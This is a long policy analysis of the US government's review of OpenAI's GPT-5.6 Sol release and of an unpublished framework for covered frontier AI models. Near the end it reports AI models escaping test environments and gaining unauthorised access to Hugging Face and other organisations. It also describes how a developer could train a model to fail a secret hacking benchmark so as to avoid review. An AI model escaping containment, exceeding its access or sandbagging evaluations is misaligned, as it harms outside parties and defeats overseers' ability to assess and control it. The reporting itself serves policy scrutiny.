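GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, the strongest of which is called Sol. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), Sol is competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, and uses about a third as many output tokens. When OpenAI tested Sol on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below "Cyber Critical", a danger threshold in the company's safety rules.

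The company admitted that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It had also spent more than 700,000 chip-hours, equal to one chip running for about 80 years, looking for universal jailbreaks.

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for a month, including in meetings that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had at the White House in early June. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 3 June that Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, had told Politico that the company liked Executive Order 14409 but would try to persuade Trump to hand the evaluations to CAISI.

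The government had reacted calmly to OpenAI's previous cyber release. On Monday 22 June the company updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of hacking skill. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had met far more political resistance, and asked what had really triggered the administration's concerns. The administration may have reacted differently simply because OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to approved security partners, whereas Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were for everyone.

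### From the request to the release

On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would first go to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this. The Information learned this from two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said Altman had called the limited preview the best path to a wide release as soon as possible.

Altman also discussed the model with Lutnick that day. According to a source cited by Axios, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The Information reported that OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials when Lutnick called Altman and warned him against moving forward without sign-off from more agencies. The Decoder repeated this account in *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Axios and The Information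 are probably describing the same conversation.

It is unclear what Lutnick wanted OpenAI to hold back. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*, took him to mean a public release, which would be consistent with the request for a limited preview. The Decoder's wording could also cover the preview. If Lutnick meant that too, he was telling OpenAI that an arrangement with two White House offices was not enough. That would be a more serious disagreement, but the only evidence for it is one ambiguous paraphrase.

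The next day, Thursday 25 June, Altman wrote in a staff memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later". Axios, citing one unnamed source, reported the same day that the request had come from ONCD and OSTP. The Information named the same two offices, although both outlets may have spoken to the same person. In a statement to CNN about collaborating with AI labs, a White House official neither confirmed nor denied the request.

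On Friday 26 June OpenAI announced that it was starting with "a limited preview" at the government's request. It said that such government control over access should not become "the long-term default", but that it was accepting the restriction for a short time because this was the strongest path to broader availability. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

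The announcement is vaguer about who chose the customers than Altman's memo is, saying only that OpenAI had shared its partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, a WIRED article reposted by the University of Georgia, describes a briefing at which OpenAI executives said the company had sent the government a list and got feedback on it. The executives could not give details of how the White House approved the names.

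Feedback could mean anything from a comment to a veto. OpenAI did not name its partners, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials rejected any. Altman evidently thought the feedback had some influence. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the number to about 20.

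CAISI then did more testing. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, and by 3 July the company was holding daily technical talks with the government, according to unnamed sources in two Axios reports. On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. Late that night OpenAI announced that it would release the model on Thursday.

Accounts differ on who, if anyone, approved the release of GPT-5.6. Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*, citing Reuters, attributed the approval to Commerce Department officials, while the German broadcaster DW attributed it to the White House. OpenAI said it came from US government leadership (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). An anonymous White House official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing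 and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

The denial is legally accurate, but it is less convincing as a description of what happened, because the government had asked OpenAI to change both the timing and the scope of its release. The accounts are easiest to reconcile if an official told OpenAI that the government no longer objected, and OpenAI treated that as permission. The White House had legal and political reasons not to call it that.

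OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Bessent. He did not describe the changes, so it is unclear which agency wanted them or whether they made the model safer. He also called the government's technical capabilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His account is more favourable than that of The Information's sources, but he had good reason to be polite on television about people who would review his next model.

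### No office had the final word

OpenAI dealt with at least four offices and departments over this release, none of which was legally responsible for approving it. ONCD and OSTP asked for the limits, Lutnick wanted more sign-offs, his department's testers examined the model, and Bessent took part in the talks.

The company therefore could not tell when it had asked enough people. It could satisfy everyone it had spoken to and then get a call from someone else, which is close to what The Information's sources described.

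Other AI companies were also confused about which agency was directing AI regulation, according to a CNN report carried by Hiru News. CNN noted that the White House had made the request to OpenAI, while Commerce had issued the export order on Anthropic. Quartz wrote that each company was improvising its own way of keeping officials informed before a major launch.

The best-supported explanation for the confusion in June is that no one had the final say. The agencies seem to have coordinated poorly rather than clashed over the model, since Lutnick is not known to have opposed the limits that ONCD and OSTP wanted. He seems to have wanted more agencies to check the model.

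Susie Wiles, the White House Chief of Staff, can settle disputes between Cabinet members. In a summer article on Chinese AI models, WIRED reported that Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross all took their positions to her, and that her decision was invariably final. One senior White House official described the debate to WIRED as "an argument with ten sides". A company has no formal way to put its case to Wiles or to find out that she has decided.

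### When consultation becomes consent

An office with a right to be consulted may come to expect a veto. Lutnick's call is the main evidence for this in the GPT-5.6 case. Executive Order 14409 gives him only a consulting role on the framework's design, yet he reportedly wanted every relevant agency to test and approve a particular model.

Lutnick may simply have wanted more influence for his department, but he also had a practical reason to want signatures. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that officials had raised no objection when Anthropic told them it planned to release Fable 5. Three days after the release, Lutnick's department restricted the model. If an agency's silence did not mean consent, explicit approval from each agency would protect both the company and the Commerce Secretary.

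The administration was already working this way with Anthropic. A US official told Axios that various agency heads gradually approved Anthropic's changes before its models returned on 1 July (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Commerce could legally insist on changes in that case because it had imposed a licence requirement. Officials seem to have used much the same procedure for GPT-5.6 without a licence requirement.

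Collecting approvals is slow even if everybody is reasonable, because one busy agency can hold up a release that nobody opposes. Suppose six agencies each have a 90% chance of approving within a week. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six approve in that time is 0.9^6, or about 53%. In reality the agencies share some test results, so their decisions are not independent and the chance is probably higher.

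The GPT-5.6 case supports the view that Lutnick treated voluntary consultations as required approvals. There is no good evidence that the NSA, CISA or the President's science adviser claimed a veto over the model, and Lutnick is not known to have claimed one for Commerce alone.

### A request and an export order

ONCD and OSTP could only ask OpenAI to limit its model, but Lutnick could have restricted foreign access to it by letter, as he had done with Anthropic 12 days before his conversation with Altman. Both methods were in use on 26 June, when OpenAI opened its preview to customers the government had approved and Lutnick loosened his export restrictions to let selected organisations use Mythos 5.

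This difference in power can easily cause disputes. If ONCD is satisfied with a release and Commerce is not, a company will give more weight to Commerce's view, so ONCD has to persuade Commerce before its own answer matters much to the company. An official who can only make requests may also resent a colleague who can threaten penalties.

The best evidence of such resentment comes from a later and rather different occasion, an innovation summit in North Carolina where officials hosted ministers from the G20 countries in early September. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported that Commerce and OSTP were competing for influence over AI policy. One source described OSTP as an office of "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory powers. A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news" and said the two were jointly leading a successful summit.

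The details in that report are mostly about logistics. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, interviewed guests by video on the first day, and Lutnick stressed that his own guests would come in person. Sources disagreed about whether better planning would have brought Elon Musk to North Carolina. Kratsios also brought up data centres, although officials had reportedly planned to avoid the subject. This looks like rivalry and bad planning, and none of it concerned a decision about a model.

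For GPT-5.6, Commerce and the two White House offices used different tools for what seems to have been the same goal. The greater effect was on the companies. According to Tom's Hardware, Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, warned that unexplained use of export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models". If he is right, Commerce can influence a release without getting involved in it, and companies may cooperate with ONCD more than its own powers would lead them to.

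### Security, trade and speed

An agency's job was an imperfect guide to its officials' positions in 2026. Security agencies might be expected to favour caution, Commerce to favour sales and the White House technology advisers to favour speed, but Lutnick, whose department promotes American business, issued the harshest restriction of the year. Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, complained that Cairncross was too slow to deal with the danger. According to WIRED, Treasury worried that a model could, even inadvertently, close trading positions or get into sensitive information at a bank and set off a crash.

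Cairncross had the security job but was not simply a hawk. The Daily Beast's *Rift Emerges Inside White House Over AI Regulation* reported that, during the argument over the executive order in May, a White House official described him as caught between David Sacks and Pete Hegseth. Sacks, the former AI czar, wanted a more hands-off approach, while Hegseth, the defense secretary, thought the draft did not go far enough.

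The clash between Cairncross and Bessent is the best-documented conflict of the period. In May, Cai and colleagues cited a senior White House official and two other people who said the two men disagreed over their "respective lanes". Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the clash had deepened by 18 June because of the dispute over Anthropic. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said on the record that the two were working closely together, but several officials had described the clash to two separate outlets, so her statement is not enough to dismiss it.

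However, the two officials were arguing about speed and Treasury's role, and neither is known to have opposed the limits on GPT-5.6. Their conflict may have made coordination worse, since officials who dislike each other's involvement are less likely to agree on a single answer for OpenAI, but no source has reported that it did.

The clearest objection to the limits came from outside the agencies. After OpenAI announced its preview, Sacks wrote on X that Trump's strategy had been to win the AI race through innovation, and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quoted him and added that two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American models in cybersecurity. If that were true, a delay would cost American companies sales and do little to keep these capabilities from attackers.

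CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks later undercut that argument, because the Chinese model was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. American models still had a lead worth protecting, at least in that skill. But Sacks could reply that a slow review would waste a lead of a few months. Neither OpenAI nor the government has disclosed what the testers found, so outsiders can't judge whether two weeks of extra testing was worth the delay.

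### Different testers, different results

Two agencies can test the same model competently and reach different conclusions if one measures what the model does alone and the other measures how much it helps a skilled attacker. In OpenAI's browser experiment, for example, Sol did not build a complete exploit by itself under OpenAI's test conditions, but a tester who gave it specialised tools, or let an expert help at the difficult steps, might get one.

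Secrecy can make disagreements between agencies worse. If the NSA keeps its evidence classified, a Commerce official may hear only that a model passed and be unable to check whether the test covered the risks Commerce is worried about.

The GPT-5.6 case offers almost no support for this explanation, though it is plausible. Axios' source mentioned CAISI's testing but no contrary result from another agency. In the Anthropic case, the US official said that both CAISI, a civilian tester, and the NSA, an intelligence agency, had found the company's early fixes inadequate.

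The agencies did disagree over who should do the testing. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that, during the debate over the executive order, Commerce officials argued that putting evaluations inside the intelligence community would discourage companies from cooperating voluntarily. They also thought other countries would begin to see American safety testing as a weapon. OpenAI's preference for CAISI is some evidence that Commerce was right about the companies, although a company may prefer the tester with the least power over it.

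### If the NSA and ONCD are satisfied but Commerce objects

Suppose a laboratory plans to release a model on 1 March. In January it asks the government whether the model is a covered frontier model. The Director of the NSA consults the required officials and finds that the model is below the threshold, and ONCD has no objection. But CAISI has also tested the model under its agreement with the laboratory, and on 20 February the Commerce Secretary objects to the release.

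All three offices could be acting sensibly. The NSA's threshold concerns cyber capabilities, so a model could fall below it and still give dangerous answers about chemistry, which CAISI also tests. Or CAISI may have found that the model's safeguards are easy to bypass. The table shows what each part of the government could do next.

| Office | What it can do | What it cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- |
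| NSA | Explain its result; reconsider if it gets new evidence | Clear the model for release |
| ONCD | Bring the agencies together; take the dispute to the Chief of Staff | Overrule Commerce |
| Commerce, through CAISI | Ask for more tests and a delay | Order a delay |
| Commerce, through BIS | Require a licence for foreign access, if the law allows it | Use export controls to bar US citizens or permanent residents |
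| The President | Tell the Commerce Secretary or the NSA Director to reconsider | Count on a court to uphold a ban on release that has no statute behind it |

The NSA's finding would mean only that the voluntary framework for covered models does not apply. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator, makes the final determination about coverage. But the order leaves Commerce's existing legal powers intact, including its export controls, so the finding would not protect the laboratory from Commerce.

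Commerce would probably begin with a request to the laboratory, which is quick and has no legal risk. If the laboratory refused, the Secretary could ask the NSA to look again or go to the Chief of Staff. ONCD could then help by getting CAISI and the NSA to compare what they had tested. If the disagreement turned out to be about chemistry, the NSA would have no reason to change its finding, and officials could discuss whether the laboratory should improve that one safeguard.

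The Secretary could instead send an "is informed" letter without waiting for other agencies. He would need to cite a ground such as an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence. The NSA's finding would make that harder to justify, particularly if he based his case on hacking, and it would still be unclear whether access to a model is an export. But the laboratory could not get the letter struck down merely because another agency disagreed, and a court might rule too late to help.

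If no letter has arrived by 1 March, the laboratory may lawfully release the model to anyone that day, unless another law or an existing export restriction prohibits it. It may also postpone the release, start with a small preview or offer Commerce more access for testing. Breaking any promise it made to CAISI in its testing agreement could be a breach of contract, but it would not make the release a crime.

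After a letter restricts all foreign access, the laboratory may still serve US citizens and permanent residents if it can identify them. It may apply for a licence, negotiate or sue, but it must stop serving other foreigners in the meantime unless a court suspends the restriction. If it had already published the model's weights on 1 March, the letter would have much less effect, because export rules largely exempt published software and people would already have copies. Commerce therefore has a strong reason to act before a laboratory releases an open-weight model.

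A laboratory's managers might decide to delay a release even if its lawyers advise going ahead. OpenAI's public launch came 13 days after its preview, and Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. If a day offline did as much harm as a day's delay, and waiting were sure to prevent a letter, a 13-day delay would be worthwhile only if the chance of a 19-day shutdown were above 13/19, or 68%. A shutdown is probably worse than a delay, though, because customers have already built products on the model. If each day offline did three times as much harm, waiting would be worthwhile at any chance above about 23%.

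The framework that the agencies finished in August may contain a procedure for this kind of dispute. Participating companies could presumably find out, but the White House has no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

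## The unpublished framework: which models are covered and who gets early access

The Trump administration finished the voluntary framework for covered frontier models by its deadline of 1 August 2026 but has not published it. An unnamed White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about a White House meeting on 4 August.

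### What officials have confirmed

The White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The official also said that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Executive Order 14409 classifies the process for testing models but not the framework, so the White House could have published the framework but chose not to.

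On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a group of companies that reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP report. Some of the companies had already sent edits to a draft. At the meeting, the companies could read the final version but not scan or photograph it. Axios reported in September that they were essentially relying on memory, so their accounts of its exact wording may be inaccurate.

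The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and on 13 October, according to the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). It appears not to have been published by 4 December.

### From the first question to the 30-day review

Suppose a laboratory has nearly finished a closed model, one whose weights it does not plan to publish, and suspects the model is very good at hacking. The order lets the laboratory ask the government whether the model is covered while still developing it, but does not specify which office to ask. In September, Axios' sources said companies still did not know how to approach the government.

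The laboratory also has to guess whether the framework covers its model. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source described the definition to Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

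The Wall Street Journal's sources described a narrower definition, under which the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art skills in cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). This definition fits the order better, since the order's test concerns only cyber capabilities. The sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to submit their models. But the Journal's version does not specify how far behind the leaders a company's model must be to escape review.

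At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models that were as close as possible to public release. This was sensible because a developer keeps training a model and adding safeguards until late in the process, so tests of an early version may not apply to the released one. However, testing late also means the developer finds out late whether its model is covered. If it plans to give the model to partners on 1 October and learns on 20 September that the model is covered, it can either give the government 11 days of access or make the partners wait.

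The tasks in the classified benchmark and the score at which a model counts as covered are both secret. The testers presumably give the model a set of hacking tasks and compare its score with the threshold. Chance would decide some close cases. If the threshold were 50 out of 100 independent tasks, a model with a 48% chance of solving each one would still reach it in more than a third of test runs. The result would also depend on which tools the testers give the model and how many attempts they allow. The order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model is covered without learning how close the result was.

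The Director of the NSA then decides which models are covered, after consulting the other officials the order names. The agency seems to want a wide view of the industry. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported on 27 August that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the programme. Taken literally, "all" goes far beyond a framework for a few closed models, but the NSA has some reason to look at more models than it ends up covering, because it can hardly rule out a model it knows nothing about.

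The government may have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the other trusted partners do. According to Axios' sources, the framework adds some detail to the order's security conditions. The government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs of who did. These precautions seem justified, since a spy would want a version with weak safeguards and a careless employee could do harm with it.

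Axios also reported in August that various administration officials would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. A month later, its sources said companies still did not know who would have access to their models. The framework may deliberately leave this open, or the companies may have forgotten or misunderstood what they read. Either way, a company would have trouble predicting how many people could see an unreleased model.

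### Who chooses the trusted partners

The order says developers would be able to "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". It says early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

On 17 July, two weeks before the framework was complete, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration had begun dictating which companies and other organisations could get the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, as carried by ChinaTechNews). One person told CNBC that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future releases. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing itself, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak.

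A White House official denied part of this, telling CNBC that the White House does not approve releases and that companies decide their timing and scope. An official had told Axios much the same about GPT-5.6. The official who spoke to CNBC does not seem to have said directly that officials never reject a partner, but the denial probably covers this, since the choice of partners is arguably part of a release's scope.

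The evidence favours CNBC's sources on whether officials had any say over partners. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had told his staff that the government was approving access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, so officials probably had a real say at least once. This does not prove that they had adopted a general rule, and GPT-5.6 was an unusual case because OpenAI was trying to avoid the treatment that Anthropic had just received. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the claim for The Next Web, but it relies on CNBC's report and so is not independent confirmation.

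CNBC also connected the change to Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the administration launched that week. One unnamed person said it would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. This would go well beyond the order, which only has the clearinghouse coordinate finding and repairing flaws. The two jobs are related, because an organisation that has to repair a flaw may need the model that found it, but a single anonymous source is weak evidence for such a large change.

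CNBC wrote that the future of Glasswing and Daybreak was in doubt. But Anthropic was still opening new tiers of restricted access for security professionals in October, so company-run programmes had not disappeared. Officials could have approved the customers privately without outsiders being able to tell.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who the framework's trusted partners would be and whether they could include foreign governments. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. The inclusion of foreign governments matters to the laboratories because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests their models before release. If the framework's confidentiality rules stopped a company from sharing a covered model with the institute, they would remove one of the few outside checks on the company's claims.

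Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gives a hypothetical example in which the administration grants early access to the Republican National Committee before an election and refuses it to the Democratic one. There is no evidence that this has happened, and a political party would be an odd choice for a programme meant to protect hospitals and power grids. But the order's other stated purpose, "secure innovation", is broad enough to justify almost any partner. A company passed over in favour of a rival would have no published criteria to cite in challenging the choice.

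### The releases since August

The order lets the company release the model more widely whenever it likes after the partners have had early access. The executives the Journal wrote about still thought skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the most obvious candidate for a review in the framework's first weeks. Axios described it as the first model to reach the highest cybersecurity risk threshold, which OpenAI had said GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below. The framework very likely covers a closed model that its own developer considers this dangerous.

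The dates are compatible with a full review. OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. If those organisations counted as trusted partners, a 30-day window would have opened on 4 August, the day officials presented the framework. But the dates do not show whether the government used the whole window or whether anyone ran the NSA's benchmark on the model. The government could also have tested Astra earlier under OpenAI's separate agreement with CAISI.

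It is harder to tell whether Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon are covered. They come from Anthropic and Google, the other two companies the Journal's sources expected the framework to affect most. But the order does not require anyone to disclose that a model is covered, how long the government had it or which partners officials discussed. A restricted launch would not show that a model is covered either, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative before the order existed.

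### Five hard cases

The order and the reported framework do not always cover the same models. The table applies each to five cases.

| Model | Under the order | Under the framework as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An open-weight American model | Could be covered | Exempt |
| An upgrade of a reviewed model | Could be covered; no special rule | Unclear |
| A model dangerous in biology but not in cyber | Not covered | Probably not covered, though accounts differ |
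| A model used only inside the laboratory | Could be covered, but the 30 days never begin | Unclear |
| A foreign model | Could be covered if the developer volunteers | Not covered |

The order's threshold applies to any AI model with strong enough cyber capabilities, whether or not the developer publishes its weights. But Axios, the Wall Street Journal and Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, republished by E&E News) all reported that the framework leaves out open-weight models. The three outlets may share some sources, because few people had seen the framework's text, but this is still the best-supported claim about its contents.

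The exemption is strange from a security point of view. A check before release is worth more for an open model, because a company can switch off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The likely motive was competition. AFP suggested that the administration wanted to help the United States keep up with China, whose leading developers publish their weights.

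A permanent exemption for open models looks risky if they are only a few months behind the best American models. Officials could have cited CAISI's July assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as some evidence that open models were too weak to worry about, because GLM-5.2 was far behind the best American models at building exploits. But on the day that assessment came out, Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 in performance. CNBC's comparison was general, so Kimi K3 may still be weaker at hacking.

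Developers often release an improved version of a model a few weeks or months after the original. The order has no rule for these upgrades, so the NSA could treat one as a new model or accept the original's test result. A new test makes sense if the developer has trained the model further and it has become better at hacking.

Upgrades that don't change the weights are a harder case. A developer could make the same model more dangerous in practice by connecting it to better hacking tools or weakening the filters that block harmful requests. A benchmark run on the bare model would still give the same score. Yet the government's dispute with Anthropic in June was about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the fix was a new classifier. A good rule would therefore have to cover tools and safeguards as well as weights. Anthropic's June promise of early access covers only models that "materially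 advance the frontier", which suggests one possible test for upgrades, though "materially" is open to interpretation.

The order instructs the agencies to assess "advanced cyber capabilities", so it does not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but is mediocre at hacking. The Journal's definition also excludes such a model. Axios' version refers more broadly to national security risks, which could include biological weapons, but the agencies probably would not extend the framework so far beyond the order.

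This gap matters more for specialised models trained mainly on genetic or protein sequences than for general-purpose models, because the general-purpose models that know most about biology tend to be good at programming too. President Biden's 2023 order set a much lower reporting threshold for the specialised models. CAISI can test models for biological risks under its own agreements, but those tests do not trigger the 30-day window.

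The government's access period ends on the date the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and its start is counted back from that date. A model used only inside the laboratory has no such date, so the period cannot be set. The laboratory can still ask whether the model is covered, but it has little reason to.

Such a model can still do harm outside the company. According to AFP, OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its software had escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week later OpenAI said its models had also targeted three other companies. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models under test had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. Officials were finishing the framework at the time, but according to Axios the final version has no process for companies to report such incidents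 publicly. Companies might still report them privately to the government. The European Union's AI Act, by comparison, requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

Nothing in the order limits it to American developers, but the Journal's sources said the framework covers only American models. It would achieve little with Chinese laboratories anyway, because a voluntary process works partly through companies' desire to stay on good terms with the government. A source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Moonshot's or Alibaba's models.

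The government could restrict how Americans use such models instead. Axios lists several ideas the administration had considered:

- an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for any breach;
- the Commerce Department's Entity List, which could effectively cut off American access to a developer's models without a licence;
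- an advisory from the NSA and ONCD discouraging their use.

None of these would give the government access to a model before release. That may not matter much for an open model, since testers can download it the day it comes out.

The exemption for open models and the focus on American companies could also backfire together. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are often the same ones. If the review delays American closed models, customers may switch to Chinese models that nobody in the US government saw before release.

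### Should the framework be secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, foreign intelligence services could learn which attacks it worries about, and perhaps which ones it uses itself. Publication would also make the test easier to game. A company needs a low score to avoid a review, and if it knew the tasks, it could train its model to fail or refuse them while leaving the rest of its hacking ability intact.

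An opinion column in Semafor extends this argument to the whole framework. The columnist sees the framework mainly as a way to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with both cyberattack and cyberdefence and which it would want to keep private. The columnist also suggests that there may be little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. That is plausible given how vague the reported definition is. If so, publishing the framework would not help an adversary much.

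Critics reply that the government can publish its rules and still protect its tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, cites export controls, where the government has for decades published thresholds such as encryption key lengths so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. She proposes similar public criteria for AI, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers can tell whether the government will want to review a model.

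The analogy is good but imperfect, because hacking ability can't be measured as exactly as the length of an encryption key. Computing power is easier to measure, but a smaller model trained on better data may be better at hacking than a larger one. A public screen would therefore flag some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. It could still be useful, because it would only determine which companies should get in touch, and the classified test could then assess their models.

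Smaller developers have the clearest complaint about fairness. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, summarises their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else has to work without knowing what the framework says. Before the August meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had made the related point that companies without a briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to take part.

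This complaint is partly overstated. The framework reportedly does not cover open models, and Axios' sources expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems too, so most small developers have nothing to submit. Martijn Rasser, of the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, argued on LinkedIn that a voluntary framework for closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, all of them large.

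The complaint is much stronger for a small company whose closed model is approaching the frontier. It may have to plan a launch, sign customers and raise money without knowing whether it faces a month-long review. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the same problem in principle, but they commented on the draft and know which officials to contact. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

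Secrecy also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If officials hold a model for the full 30 days because they are short of staff, or reject a partner for political reasons, outsiders have no rule to judge them by. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more generally to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

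Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, among others. From January, a committee could subpoena the framework and read it in private. That would provide some check on favouritism, but it would not help a small laboratory that needs to know the rules.

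The agencies have already published a conclusion without revealing their methods. On 2 December, ONCD, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement about discoveries by American AI developers that affect the security of some encryption now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies withheld the names of the affected systems, which would have helped attackers.

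A similar approach would work for much of the framework. The NSA has good reasons to keep its hacking tasks, and perhaps the exact threshold, secret. But a foreign spy seems unlikely to benefit from knowing which office a developer should contact, how soon it can expect an answer or what makes an organisation a trusted partner.

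## What a voluntary framework can require of a private lab

The framework for covered frontier models cannot legally require anything of a laboratory that does not join. The Trump administration made participation voluntary in Executive Order 14409, and no federal statute requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. It is harder to say whether a laboratory can decline without serious consequences, because that depends on what else the government can do to it.

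### Sections 3(c) and 5 of the order

Section 3(c), as printed in the Federal Register, prohibits reading the section on frontier models as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. Because "preclearance" is a broad word, officials could not easily get around the clause by calling an approval something other than a licence.

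However, section 3(c) only tells officials how to interpret section 3. It does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law, and section 5(a) leaves agencies free to use powers they already have under other statutes. Trump could also replace the order with a stricter one, though he would need a statute to support it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit scheme in June, because the order invokes no specific statute and courts would quickly have stopped such a scheme. If that is right, the administration gave up very little by including section 3(c).

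Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials kept a model for 40 days instead of 30, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order. But the section gives officials no power over companies, and a company can still argue in court that an official violated a statute or the Constitution.

Section 3(b) only lists what developers "would be able to" do under the framework, so a developer that does none of it breaks no rule.

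### The White House Accord

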